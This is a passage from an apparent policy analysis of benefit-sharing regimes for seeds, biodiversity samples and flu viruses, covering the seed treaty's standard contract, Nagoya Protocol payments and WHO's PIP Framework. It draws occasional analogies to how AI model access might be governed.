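The exemption in the second row treats access for further breeding as a benefit, because breeders make new varieties out of existing ones, including their competitors'. A company that lets rivals breed from its new wheat contributes to the shared pool of breeding material, while a company that doesn't pays money instead. Euroseeds, which represents European seed companies, defends this reasoning in *Enhancing the Functioning of the MLS* (2025), which describes free access for further breeding as a non-monetary benefit in its own right.

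This benefit is real, but it goes mostly to other breeders. A farmer in Mali gains only if somebody uses the variety to breed one that suits Malian fields. The exemption is also wider than it may sound, because plant variety rights, the usual form of protection in Europe, give a company control over sales of its seed but generally let rivals breed from the variety. A company can therefore have the exclusive right to sell a successful variety bred from genebank material and owe nothing.

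### What users have taken out and paid in

The system works as a way of distributing seed. By August 2025, FAO had recorded 116,763 contracts covering more than 7 million samples, with providers in 69 countries and users in 189. About 43% of the samples were wheat and 15% were rice. International institutions, mainly the CGIAR centres, supplied around 87% of the total.

Of the roughly 6 million samples that CGIAR sent out between 2007 and mid-2025, 80% went to Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Near East, and 5% went to North America. Judging by where the samples were sent, the pool mainly serves users in poorer regions rather than moving material from poor farmers to rich companies.

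Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable breeder, made the first payment due under the contract in June 2018, 12 years after governments adopted it. The payment was $119,083. According to Wageningen University & Research's *First Royalty payment to the Treaty’s Benefit-sharing Fund* (2018), this was 0.77% of the seed sales of ten varieties, which implies sales of about $15.5 million. Nunhems had signed its SMTA in 2010 to get seed from the Dutch national genebank. It owed the money because it had restricted others' use of the varieties. HortiDaily's *Plant breeder shares profits with growers in developing countries* mentions that they were patented in the United States.

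Another Dutch company, Bejo, has also paid. A smaller firm that Bejo bought in 2015 had ordered the genebank seed, as Wageningen University & Research's *Dutch seed company Bejo pays into Benefit-sharing Fund* explains, and Bejo paid a percentage of the resulting seed sales.

These payments go into the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which gives grants to projects that help farmers and local seed systems. The fund has paid out more than $35 million to over 100 projects, according to the Crop Trust, an organisation that finances crop collections. Spain, speaking for the European group in Lima, said that only 2% of contributions to the fund were mandatory payments by users. If that share held for the $35 million, users would have paid about $700,000 of it under the contract.

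Governments have given most of the rest. FAO's *Report of the Standing Committee on the Funding Strategy and Resource Mobilisation*, a draft from 2022, thanks the European Union, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland for supporting the fund's fifth round of grants. It also thanks SEMAE, the French seed industry association, for voluntarily giving €175,000 a year in 2020 and 2021, which was more each year than the payment Nunhems was obliged to make. The private sector made no voluntary contributions in 2024 and 2025, according to a paragraph in the Lima funding resolution that delegates agreed to delete at the US's proposal.

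### Why so little became due

Inf'OGM (2018), a French news service critical of genetic engineering, reported that FAO attributed the late start to the years it takes to breed new varieties. This explanation is convincing for the early period, since eight years passed between Nunhems's contract and its payment. It becomes less convincing with time, because genebanks have been sending out seed under the SMTA since 2007, and many of the early samples should by now have ended up in products on sale.

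Many signatories could never owe anything. Most of the contracts were with public institutions, according to the trade magazine Seed World. A university that studies drought tolerance, for example, has no seed sales to pay on. Companies that sell seed can stay exempt by letting other breeders use their varieties.

Companies can also avoid the pool altogether, and the contract gives them some reason to. It lasts as long as the treaty and sets no minimum amount of genebank material below which a variety stops counting. Each cross with an unrelated line roughly halves the share of the original sample's genes, so after seven crosses less than 1% is left on average. If the variety still contains some of that material and is closed to rivals, the company owes the full 0.77%. It also has to keep pedigree records for as long as the contract lasts to know whether it owes anything. A firm that has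 spent decades developing its own breeding lines may decide that an old landrace isn't worth the trouble.

The standard contract is weaker when breeders can easily get the same seed elsewhere without it. ProSpecieRara, a Swiss foundation that conserves old crop varieties, describes how this happened with sorghum. The US Department of Agriculture held copies of samples from ICRISAT, the CGIAR centre responsible for sorghum, and supplied them without an SMTA. Over six years, the department's customers ordered four times as many of these seeds from it as from ICRISAT. The complaint goes back at least to 2011, when the researcher Edward Hammond wrote a briefing on it.

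### Twelve years of trying to fix it

The Governing Body set up a working group in 2013 to raise payments from users. The group met 14 times and proposed a subscription. A company would pay a small percentage of its yearly seed sales, whether or not it had used genebank material in those seeds, and could then order any genebank material it wanted. The fund would get money every year, without a decade's wait for a variety that might be exempt, and nobody would have to trace pedigrees.

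A draft from June 2019 combined this with a longer list of crops. It would also have ended the exemption by making companies pay on open varieties too, though at a lower rate than on closed ones. Talks collapsed that November, mostly over sequence data. Governments revived the group in 2022 and used the 2019 draft as their starting point.

The parties disagreed about whether subscribing should be the only way to get samples. Most developing countries said it should, but many rich countries wanted to keep single access as well, which lets a company take a few samples and pay only on the products that come out of them.

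Seed companies also want single access, and Euroseeds gives a reasonable explanation. A vegetable breeder that needs a lot of new genetic material would probably subscribe, but a maize or soybean company that rarely uses the pool would not, because it would have to pay on its entire turnover. Euroseeds predicts that only some companies of the first kind would join a subscription-only system. It proposes offering a full subscription, a subscription for one crop and single access, with firms of fewer than 50 staff exempt. It also wants the duty to trace material to end once the genebank's share of a pedigree falls below a set level, unless the material contributed a commercially valuable trait.

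The industry group is arguing for cheaper terms for its members, but its basic point is hard to dispute, because no government can make a company order seed from a genebank. The proposal's main weakness is that single access is close to the current system, which has produced 2% of the money in the fund.

The rates were just as hard to settle. Seed World mentions some precedent for a subscription rate of about 0.01% of sales. At that rate, a company with $1 billion in seed sales would pay $100,000 a year for the whole pool, not much more than the $77,000 it would owe today on one closed variety with sales of $10 million. Proposals from different regions sometimes differed tenfold. Companies also worried about paying twice, since the biodiversity treaties have their own payment rules. Seed World's *Strengthening the Multilateral System* (2025) lists overlapping obligations among their biggest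 concerns.

Digital sequence information, which means genetic sequences and related data in digital form, lets a breeder work without the seed. She can find a useful gene variant in a public database and edit it into her own wheat. She never signs an SMTA because she doesn't receive seed from a genebank.

The two sides agree that gene sequences are hard to trace to a source, but they disagree about payment. Euroseeds says that most sequences occur in many species, so nobody can assign them to one crop. Down To Earth's *Plant treaty* describes a letter in which a group of Indian scientists and campaigners says that a sequence's origin is hard to trace once somebody has uploaded it. Developing countries wanted the contract to require payments for sequence data. Some rich countries replied that the data fell outside the treaty and that any payment should be voluntary. Euroseeds would let a full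 subscription cover all sequence data from crops, if subscribers owed nothing on their seed sales to the separate fund under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

The list of crops became a bargaining chip. Rich countries argued that a pool covering every crop would attract more users and therefore more money. Developing countries had heard this argument before and were reluctant to add more seed when they had received so little in return. The record gives them some support, because the pool has more than doubled since 2013 without producing much in payments. However, adding samples of the same crops is not quite the same as adding new crops.

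The Governing Body met in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025 to finish negotiating the new contract. The working group had agreed on much of the text, but FAO recorded that it did so on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Most of the week's bargaining took place in private. On the last evening the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, presented a compromise. Governments would adopt the contract at once, then set the rates and settle the list of crops at their next session. In the meantime, an advisory group would look at sequence data.

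Switzerland, the United States, Canada, South Korea and several European countries supported the proposal. The African states opposed it, as did India, speaking for the developing countries of Asia and for Latin America and the Near East. They objected to the payment structure, the treatment of sequence data, and being given a complicated legal text on the final evening, in English only. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), in *Seed Treaty*, written for Third World Network, say that the proposal clearly favoured developed countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin is more neutral but describes a similar trade, in which developing countries would largely have conceded single access and given up compulsory payments for sequence data in the contract in return for more talks.

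The treaty's parties decide by consensus, and they did not reach it on the chair's proposal. They took note of the proposal without adopting it, so the 2006 contract remains in force with its original rates.

### What the exemption would reward in AI

The SMTA's payment rule would have a different effect if it were applied to a frontier model. Suppose two companies each train such a model further to make a chemistry assistant. The first keeps its assistant on its own computers and sells access to it. Under the seed rule, it owes a share of its sales because others can't build on the assistant. The second publishes its assistant's weights, so it owes nothing.

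A company that leaves its new wheat variety open to others is the more generous one, and does no great harm. But openly releasing a chemistry model is the one step that a company can't reverse, so the same rule would give a discount for the release that a safety regulator might most want to prevent.

A discount of 0.77% would rarely persuade a company to let others breed from its varieties, since giving up control of a $10 million product would save it only $77,000. But a rate that low has also raised almost nothing for the seed fund, and a rate high enough to matter to poor countries would give companies a stronger incentive to release their varieties openly. The lower rate for open varieties in the 2019 draft would have a similar but weaker effect. The flat rate in the present contract avoids the problem, because a company that chooses it pays 0.5% whether or not others may breed from its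 varieties.

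## Why have deals made country by country returned so little?

Most plants, animals and microbes other than crop seeds have no shared pool and no standard contract, so a user has to make a deal with each country that supplies material. The Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, has set the rules for these deals since it came into force in 2014. By March 2026 it had 142 parties, and 22 countries had reported receiving a total of about $54 million. That is far more than users have paid under the seed contract, but only about $6 million a year.

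### One sample, two governments

The Convention on Biological Diversity already called for a permit and a contract in 1992, but it was weak once the material had left the country. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, from Germany's nature conservation agency (BfN), attributes the poor results of those years partly to restrictive rules in provider countries and partly to missing enforcement in user countries. If a laboratory in Hamburg worked on leaves taken from Cameroon without permission, the Convention didn't clearly oblige any German authority to check.

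The Nagoya Protocol made user countries responsible for checking compliance. Under Article 15, each party must take measures to ensure that people who use genetic resources on its territory obtained them with the consent and contract that the provider country's law requires (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources*, 2025). German officials, for example, have to check whether a German laboratory has obeyed Cameroonian law.

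Suppose the botanist from the earlier example works in Germany and her shrub grows in Cameroon, whose procedure appears in the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026). The Secretariat is the Convention's permanent office, and it prepared this analysis for the second official review of the Protocol. To get one sample lawfully, she goes through roughly these steps:

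1. She looks up Cameroon's rules in the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, the Protocol's public website. She also checks that no special treaty, such as the one for crop seeds, covers her plant.
2. She applies to the competent national authority for prior informed consent, which in Cameroon lasts one year.
3. During that year she negotiates a contract with whoever provides the plant. Under Cameroon's 2021 law, it must specify how she will use the plant sustainably and how she will share the benefits.
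4. Once she has both documents, she can ask for an access permit. Cameroon should then publish the permit in the Clearing-House, which makes it an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate names the permit holder and the material, and states whether the use is commercial.
5. Back in Germany, she has a duty of care under EU Regulation 511/2014. She must exercise "due diligence" to establish that she obtained the leaves lawfully and that the benefits are shared fairly. She files a declaration about this with the German authority.
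6. If her work leads to a product, the authority needs another declaration at the final stage of development.

The German authority can check her papers quickly if she has a certificate, but otherwise it may have to write to Cameroon and wait for an answer.

These steps cover one plant from one country. If she also wants a related shrub from Peru, she has to start again, and Peru's procedure ends with two documents, a government resolution and an access contract. Palau requires every contract to cover fourteen set points. Malaysia has a national law, and its states of Sabah and Sarawak have their own. Some countries ask for much less, and 21 have told the Secretariat that they don't require consent.

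### How much of the machinery exists

The Secretariat compared the position in March 2026 with that in February 2018, when the Protocol had 105 parties.

| What the country has | Parties in 2018 (of 105) | Parties in 2026 (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| A national focal point | 103 | 138 |
| Laws, rules or policies on ABS | 75 | 110 |
| An authority that can grant access | 57 | 105 |
| At least one checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
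| Permits issued | 19 | 64 |
| Certificates published | 12 | 34 |
| Checkpoint reports published | 0 | 15 |

Most countries now have an official who answers enquiries, but few have a system that can follow a sample abroad. Only 66 of the 110 countries with laws or policies told the CBD Secretariat that they had all the measures they needed.

A checkpoint is an office that asks users where their material came from and whether they had consent. Governments have given this task to patent offices, border posts and research agencies, among others. South Korea has six checkpoints in different ministries. Ethiopia has one and is still revising its laws to add customs and the patent office. Checkpoints in only 33 countries had collected any information from users. By March 2026, 15 countries had published 371 checkpoint reports, while governments had issued about 24,000 permits. Some of those permits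 were ordinary export permits, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

These figures come mainly from governments' reports about themselves. Only 96 of the 142 parties had submitted their first national report by the cut-off date, and those that had applied different standards when answering "yes". IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) reproduces the review's draft findings with suggested changes. According to those draft findings, the data do not show whether the institutions work.

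### Where the $54 million went

In July 2026 Van Vooren and Gevrenova, two lawyers at Covington & Burling, published a review of all 103 national reports that governments had uploaded in the first half of the year. They found that 65 of these countries had ABS legislation, and checked this against the laws themselves. Only 22 had reported receiving any money. The total was about $50 million for genetic resources and another $4 million for traditional knowledge about them.

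The reports covered 8.5 years on average, which gives $6.2 million a year, or $280,000 for each country that received something. Across all 65 countries with laws, the average is $96,000 a year, which may not pay for the office that issues the permits.

India received $35.1 million, almost two-thirds of the total. Costa Rica received $5.3 million, South Africa $4.6 million, Indonesia $2.4 million and Brazil $2 million. The other 17 countries received about $4.6 million between them, or around $32,000 a year each if their reports covered the average period.

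The CBD Secretariat estimated a total of $53 million from 23 countries, with more than four-fifths going to India, Costa Rica and South Africa. Its close match with the other count is only weak confirmation, because both depend largely on the same government reports. Many of those reports were ambiguous, so the Secretariat averaged the lowest and highest plausible totals.

The true amount could well be higher. South Korea keeps its figures secret to protect companies, South Africa left out payments made directly to harvesters, and many governments have no system for tracking what they receive. But Brazil's $2 million covers about 25 years, beginning long before the Protocol existed.

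The total also doesn't account for what governments spend on running their systems. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration and related costs between 2020 and May 2025. Nobody knows how much of the $54 million reached conservation projects.

Covington advises drug, food and cosmetics companies on these rules. Van Vooren also represents industry on the steering committee of a new UN fund for sequence data, and the article recommends that kind of multilateral payment. The Secretariat's figures support the article's sums, but these ties are a reason for more caution about the two lawyers' explanation for the low total.

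### Costs, detours and weak enforcement

Van Vooren and Gevrenova mainly blame transaction costs. Companies face more than 100 national laws, and the two lawyers estimate that a single large company can spend from several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year on compliance. They say a few spend over $10 million each, which is more than all the benefits that countries reported in an average year. These estimates come from their law firm's own practice and are not backed by company accounts, and the firm earns money from compliance work.

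The evidence is better for the burden on governments. A permit office may need specialists in biodiversity law, genetics, biotechnology and contract negotiation, and the CBD Secretariat reports that many authorities are short of them. In some countries the official who answers researchers' questions also has to follow the international negotiations. German officials sometimes had to drop proceedings because provider countries did not reply when asked whether their laws applied to the case.

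Some governments may also have set their prices too high. Peru asks for 15% of net sales when a product draws on traditional knowledge, about twenty times the rate in the seed contract. Peru told the Secretariat that users found the rate too high and that it may have made agreements harder to reach.

Users who find one country's rules too burdensome can try to get samples from another. Berman and Van Vooren (2025) write in *Access and benefit sharing*, a commentary in a public health journal, that researchers avoid getting pathogens from countries with burdensome ABS rules, and that some wait until an infected traveller brings the pathogen to a country without such rules. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, says that since 2018 vaccine makers have reported delays of three weeks to nine months in getting seasonal influenza samples. IFPMA has paid Covington, Van Vooren's law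 firm, for research on pathogen sharing, so the two sources are not independent. Neither gives a count of how often researchers avoid a country because of its rules.

Some countries exempt material acquired before the Convention came into force, so a researcher may be able to use a plant specimen that a botanical garden already held by then. She may also find the species in a country that doesn't require consent, or work from a published gene sequence. The country that hoped to provide the plant then gets nothing, often without anyone breaking the law.

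Provider countries worry more about users who do break the law. Of the 78 countries with rules on users' compliance with foreign ABS laws, 19 had dealt with a breach. Germany had fined two users and let others obtain the missing papers afterwards. Britain had sent 12 letters of advice. The Secretariat describes the level of identified breaches as very low. This could mean that most users obey the rules, but it is at least as plausible that few officials are looking, since most countries' checkpoints have never received any information.

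Weak enforcement also raises transaction costs. According to the draft findings in the IIFB document, countries that fear misuse abroad are more inclined to adopt cautious access rules and build their own tracking systems. Companies face more paperwork partly because provider countries don't trust the checkpoints in the companies' home countries. The paperwork that companies complain about and the weak checkpoints that provider countries complain about make each other worse.

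The United States never ratified the Convention and is not a party to the Protocol. A laboratory in Boston still needs Cameroon's permission to collect plants in Cameroon, and Cameroon can still try to enforce the contract, but the United States has no duty under the Protocol to check the laboratory's papers. Because the American biotechnology industry is so large, this gap could cost provider countries a lot of money, though neither the Secretariat nor the Covington lawyers estimate how much.

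### Was there ever much money to share?

Even a well-enforced system would collect little if few samples led to profitable products. Costa Rica, which has received more than any country except India, told the CBD Secretariat that its first commercial agreements, in the 1990s, were mostly with drug companies and brought no significant benefits. Over the past decade it has worked with makers of cosmetics, plant-based medicines and food supplements, whose products reach the market sooner.

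Most of the permits governments reported were for non-commercial research, which produces no sales revenue to share. Among countries that received money for genetic resources, 22 reported access fees or upfront payments, while only 12 reported royalties, milestone payments or licence fees. One Ethiopian agreement provided for $50,000 at the start, $2,000 a year and 3.5% of net profits. If no product makes a profit, only the fixed payments are due, and the annual ones would take 25 years to add up to the initial $50,000.

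Some money may still come. The Protocol has been in force for only 12 years, and the Secretariat notes that commercial development can take decades. But after the experience with crop seeds, a poor country would be rash to budget for that money.

India is the main evidence that a government can do better under the same treaty. It reported training more than 256,000 people in access and benefit sharing, far more than any other country, so its income may partly reflect the effort it put into the system. A small country could not easily do the same, and a single case is not enough to separate the effect of good administration from that of India's size and natural wealth.

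### What the money leaves out

Defenders of the Protocol reply that it had purposes besides royalties. *Decolonization of Global Health Law* treats control over genetic resources and a share of the profits as parts of the remedy for colonial exploitation. On this view, requiring a foreign company to ask permission has value even if its product fails. Van Vooren and Gevrenova partly agree, describing the Protocol as part of a cultural shift towards treating genetic resources as national heritage.

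Non-monetary benefits are also much more common than payments. Of the 74 countries that require consent, 59 reported receiving non-monetary benefits and 28 reported receiving money. In Malawi, researchers received training in genomic analysis, and foreign partners funded doctoral and master's students, including their tuition and laptops. A sandalwood project in Ethiopia created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity connection that gave a village pumped water around the clock.

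It is hard to tell how typical these cases are. The most common non-monetary benefit was shared information and research results, which could mean a valuable dataset or just a copy of a journal article. The draft findings call on countries to document the quality, value and delivery of such benefits, which suggests that many don't yet.

The record on indigenous peoples is similarly mixed. The Protocol requires governments to take measures to protect indigenous peoples' rights over traditional knowledge and over genetic resources they hold. By 2026, 74 countries had measures for sharing benefits from such resources with indigenous peoples. The Clearing-House listed 44 sets of community protocols and customary laws, up from three in 2018. In these, communities set out how outsiders should deal with them.

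In practice, only ten countries reported receiving money for traditional knowledge, and about 3% of published certificates cover it. Bhutan, one of the few with detailed figures, received $35,539, of which $29,096 went directly to community groups. In August 2026 the IIFB, which speaks for indigenous peoples in the Convention's talks, expressed concern that progress had been only moderate.

### One vaccine, more than 250 sequences

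Separate deals become much harder when one product draws on material from many places. The DSI Scientific Network, a group that stresses the benefits of open access to sequence data, examined the design of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. Berman and Van Vooren report its finding that developing the vaccine could require more than 250 pathogen sequences, some from pathogens other than the one that caused the pandemic.

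Three sets of rules could apply to each genetic sequence used to develop a vaccine: national laws under the Nagoya Protocol, which cover sequence data in at least 39 countries; the new UN fund for such data; and the planned Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. A vaccine that used 250 sequences would therefore raise 750 legal questions. At an hour each, they would take a lawyer more than four months of full-time work, which might have to start before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

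Payments could add up in the same way. If each of the 250 sequences carried a royalty of only 0.1%, the royalties would total a quarter of the vaccine's sales. No provider would have a reason to lower its own rate to reduce that total.

This is close to a worst case. Many sequences may come from the same country or from countries that make no claim on them, so one answer could settle dozens of questions. Companies also had COVID-19 vaccines ready within a year of the virus's first published sequence, so legal obligations evidently did not stop them, though the sequence fund and the PABS system did not yet exist. The case study is best read as a warning about how such obligations could add up in future.

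### Choosing AI partners one at a time

An AI developer that selects partners individually, as Anthropic did at the start of Project Glasswing, creates the same kind of costs. Somebody has to check each applicant, agree terms with it, inspect its security and monitor how it uses the model. Much of this work costs about the same for small applicants as for large ones.

If the legal work and security checks for one agreement cost the applicant $50,000, a large bank would hardly notice, but a university laboratory with a yearly budget of $250,000 would spend a fifth of it. Comparing models from three developers, each with its own terms, could cost the laboratory $150,000.

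The DSI Scientific Network makes a similar point about sequence data in an appeal publicised by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology. The network warns that more complex rules and higher research costs would hit developing countries disproportionately because they have the least money to spare. The appeal doesn't include a measurement of this effect, but any fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. The developer also has to pay for its side of each agreement. Admitting fifty small clinics could cost it nearly fifty times as much as admitting one large software company, so it has a good reason to start with the software company.

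## Can benefits be secured before an emergency?

A country in an epidemic needs vaccine within months, when every other country wants it too, so a royalty that arrives ten years later is of little use. For influenza, governments therefore tried to agree on the benefits before a pandemic. Since 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has asked flu vaccine makers for a set-aside, a share of their pandemic production promised in advance, free or at a reduced price, in exchange for the viruses they work with. There has been no flu pandemic since then, so the promises are untested.

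### Indonesia stops sending samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. WHO has coordinated a network of laboratories for this since 1952. National laboratories send samples to a few specialised centres, which assess the viruses and prepare versions that companies can use to make vaccine. Before 2011, companies got these viruses free, and the countries that supplied them had no claim on the vaccine.

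Indonesia had more reason than most countries to object. H5N1, a bird flu virus, infected people there from July 2005, and by April 2009 it had killed 115 of the 141 people with confirmed infections. In the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), the record of an American workshop, the Indonesian professor Makarim Wibisono recounts how the country sought supplies. Indonesia's health minister led a delegation to WHO to ask for a stockpile of vaccine, and learned that WHO had no way to supply countries directly. The delegation then tried the maker of the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The company said Indonesia would have to wait two years because other buyers had already reserved the supply.

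An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged attempts to patent modified versions of shared H5N1 samples without the supplying countries' consent (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). In December 2006 Indonesia announced that it would stop sharing its H5N1 viruses.

Indonesia based its legal argument on the Convention on Biological Diversity. It claimed that a virus found in Indonesia was its sovereign property and that nobody could use it without Indonesia's consent. Fidler, a law professor, thought the Convention was a poor fit because it protects resources that countries conserve, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everybody wanted to get rid of it. But he accepted that Indonesia had a plausible case, since the network for sharing virus samples had no treaty behind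 it. The United States argued that new international health regulations, in force from June 2007, obliged countries to share samples, but the regulations mention only "public health information".

Accounts differ on when Indonesia relented. The National Academies give March 2007, after a meeting organised by WHO. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia refused to share viruses for most of the year, though it shared some from September. The later date fits better with Fidler's account, in which the two sides were still deadlocked before WHO's member states held their annual World Health Assembly in May.

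The refusal did get governments to negotiate. The Assembly opened talks that month, and they took four years. During the talks, a new flu strain, H1N1, spread around the world and revived the same fears about who would get vaccine, according to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*. On 24 May 2011 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. The framework is a resolution, so it doesn't legally bind governments, but the contracts made under it bind the companies that sign them. It covers only flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, not seasonal flu.

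### The contract inside the network

Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), a country that sends a sample to the network consents to its onward transfer and use, subject to two standard contracts, so a company doesn't have to ask each country separately.

The first contract, SMTA 1, binds the laboratories inside the network. A laboratory normally accepts it by accepting WHO's terms of reference, without signing anything else. The laboratory may pass samples to any other member on the same terms, and to an outsider only if the outsider has concluded the second contract. It records each shipment in an electronic tracking system. It must actively seek the participation of scientists from the laboratories where the samples originated, and credit them in publications. If two laboratories have a dispute, WHO's Director-General can recommend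 a solution but can't impose one. The contract runs until the end of 2031 unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

SMTA 1 also says that neither laboratory "should" seek patents on the samples. This answers only part of Indonesia's complaint, because the wording is weak and the rule applies only inside the network. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, a briefing from the Global Health Centre in Geneva, that the contracts signed with parties outside the network generally leave companies free to patent their products.

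### The contract with manufacturers

The second contract, SMTA 2, is between WHO and an outside recipient, such as a vaccine company or a university. The country that supplied the virus is not a party. The recipient chooses which benefits to provide. A manufacturer of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two from a list of six options. A manufacturer of other products, such as diagnostic tests, must choose one from a different list of six, which shares two options with the first. A university only has to "consider contributing".

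Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023) lists the terms companies had chosen by February of that year. The organisation criticises the system, but it took the terms from contracts WHO had published, 14 with vaccine makers and two with other manufacturers.

| Option | Open to | Companies that had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine production, as the company makes it | Vaccine and antiviral makers | 14 |
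| Reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices | Vaccine and antiviral makers | 14 |
| Donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses | Vaccine and antiviral makers | None |
| Reserve an agreed number of antiviral courses at affordable prices | Vaccine and antiviral makers | None |
| License technology to manufacturers in developing countries at a fair royalty | All manufacturers | None |
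| License technology to them, or to WHO, without a royalty | All manufacturers | None |
| Donate diagnostic kits | Makers of other products | One, which promised 25 million syringes instead |
| Reserve diagnostic kits at affordable prices | Makers of other products | One, for at least 250,000 kits |
| Support flu laboratories in developing countries | Makers of other products | None |
| Support the transfer of technology to developing countries | Makers of other products | None |

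Twelve of the 14 companies each promised a total of 10% of their production, although the first two options together seem to require 20% from a vaccine maker that picks both. Nine of the twelve split this into 8% donated and 2% reserved. Sanofi promised the most, with 7.5% donated and 7.5% reserved. A company on the usual terms that made 50 million doses in a pandemic would give WHO 4 million and sell it another 1 million at a low price. At 10% under each option, it would give WHO 5 million and sell it another 5 million.

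A footnote in WHO's template allows companies to negotiate within a range of 5% to 20%. If that range applies to each option, the lowest permitted total is 10%, which is what most companies agreed to. Most deals still fall outside the range because they reserve less than 5%. Only Sanofi and Thailand's state manufacturer, with 5% of each, meet the minimum on both options. The usual split is still better for poor countries than an even split, because more of the doses are free.

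The absence of licences matters because a country that can make its own vaccine doesn't have to wait for anyone else's. Third World Network argued in 2011 that technology sharing should have been compulsory, and blamed resistance from rich countries, particularly the United States. Companies sometimes grant such licences by other routes. In May 2026 the Medicines Patent Pool (2026), which negotiates licences for generic medicines, announced that Roche would let other manufacturers supply its flu drug baloxavir in 129 countries.

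### A way round the signature

SMTA 2 originally applied only to those who received viruses from the network, so a company could avoid it by paying someone else to do the laboratory work. Suppose a vaccine maker hires a university to test its vaccine against H5N1. The university receives the virus and signs a contract that obliges it to consider contributing something. The company gets the results it needs for approval but owes nothing, because it never received the virus itself.

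WHO's advisory group warned governments about this loophole in January 2019. Australia and South Africa led five rounds of consultation, and in May the Assembly added a footnote to the contract. A manufacturer must now sign its own SMTA 2 if it has a contract or formal agreement for someone else to use the material on its behalf. The rule covers work towards selling a product, supplying it to the public or getting it approved. It took effect on 28 May 2019, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022). Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reported that WHO declined to say whether any company had used the loophole.

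The footnote applies only where there is an agreement. A company still owes nothing if it only reads a university's published results or works only from a virus's published genetic sequence. Indonesia and Thailand wanted the same rules for sequences as for samples, while the United States put on record that the change didn't cover sequences. A 2026 review, *Navigating the policy landscape*, confirms that sequence data still fall outside the contract's definition of biological material. In 2019 WHO thought manufacturers still needed physical viruses for testing.

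### The annual bill

The contracts provide vaccine only in a pandemic, but the PIP Framework also raises money every year. Companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or diagnostics and use the network pay WHO a partnership contribution. The Framework sets the total contribution at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. The total was therefore $28 million a year, and it rose to $33.7 million from 2025.

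Governments left the division of this bill for later. The text says only that companies' shares should be transparent and fair and reflect their "nature and capacities". Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) reported that WHO's advisory group was still discussing a formula with industry in October 2012, the year when payments were due to start. The shares now depend on sales of seasonal flu products, according to Morich and colleagues. If the split is strictly proportional, it works like this:

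company's payment = total bill × (company's seasonal flu sales ÷ all contributors' seasonal flu sales)

A company with a tenth of the sales would then pay about $3.4 million a year. To find the companies that should pay, WHO sends a questionnaire each year. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the questionnaire goes to existing contributors, companies and institutions doing flu research, and everyone recorded as having received virus material.

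The seasonal flu vaccine market was worth about $9 billion in 2025, so the whole bill is less than 0.4% of sales, about half the rate in the seed contract. Yet the flu scheme has raised hundreds of times as much as the seed contract. In January 2026, Morich and colleagues put the total since 2012 at $355 million, 97% of what WHO had expected. Health Policy Watch reported in 2017 that some flu companies had paid late.

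Companies in the flu system pay for using the network, so nobody has to prove which product came from which virus. Flu vaccine also sells every year, so there is always income to charge. Suerie Moon, who wrote the finance section of the Geneva briefing, warns that this would be hard to repeat for other diseases, because many companies working on them are small, depend on public money and may never sell a product. She suggests charging them a subscription for access, with governments paying most of the cost at the start.

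Most of the money pays for laboratories, disease surveillance, drug regulation and pandemic planning in poorly prepared countries, and a smaller part is held back for the next pandemic. WHO counts 86 countries that have received support. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the programme with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach a WHO standard for both vaccines and medicines, though WHO chose that testimonial for its own anniversary page. Divided evenly among the 86 countries, $350 million would be about $4 million each over 14 years. In her *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat*, Anne Huvos, who runs the programme at WHO, calls the funds "limited" and a supplement to other money, which seems fair.

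### What WHO has been promised

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, published for the 2026 anniversary, gives larger figures than its critics do. Most of the differences come from what each side counts and when.

WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA 2s. Knowledge Ecology International found only 16 with manufacturers in February 2023, so most of the rest are probably with universities and research institutes. All the academic contracts it reviewed contained the same vague promise to consider contributing, so the number of contracts is a poor guide to the benefits.

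WHO says it has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, including both free and reduced-price doses. This is close to the average of about 10.5% across the 14 contracts, which is above the usual 10% because Sanofi and Seqirus promised more. At the American workshop, Huvos estimated that roughly 10% of production would be about 400 million doses. That is one dose for every 20 people in the world, or enough for one person in 40 if each needs two. It could protect health workers and some of the people at highest risk in poorer countries, but far from whole populations.

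WHO also reports up to 5 million courses of antivirals, but Knowledge Ecology International wrote that no antiviral maker had signed. The most likely explanation is that one signed after February 2023, though WHO's anniversary page doesn't name the supplier. The 250,000 diagnostic kits that WHO had secured by December 2025 match the number that Quidel, an American company, promised in August 2016. If the kits come from Quidel, this part of the reserve hasn't grown in nine years, and someone will still have to buy them.

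### Would the vaccine arrive?

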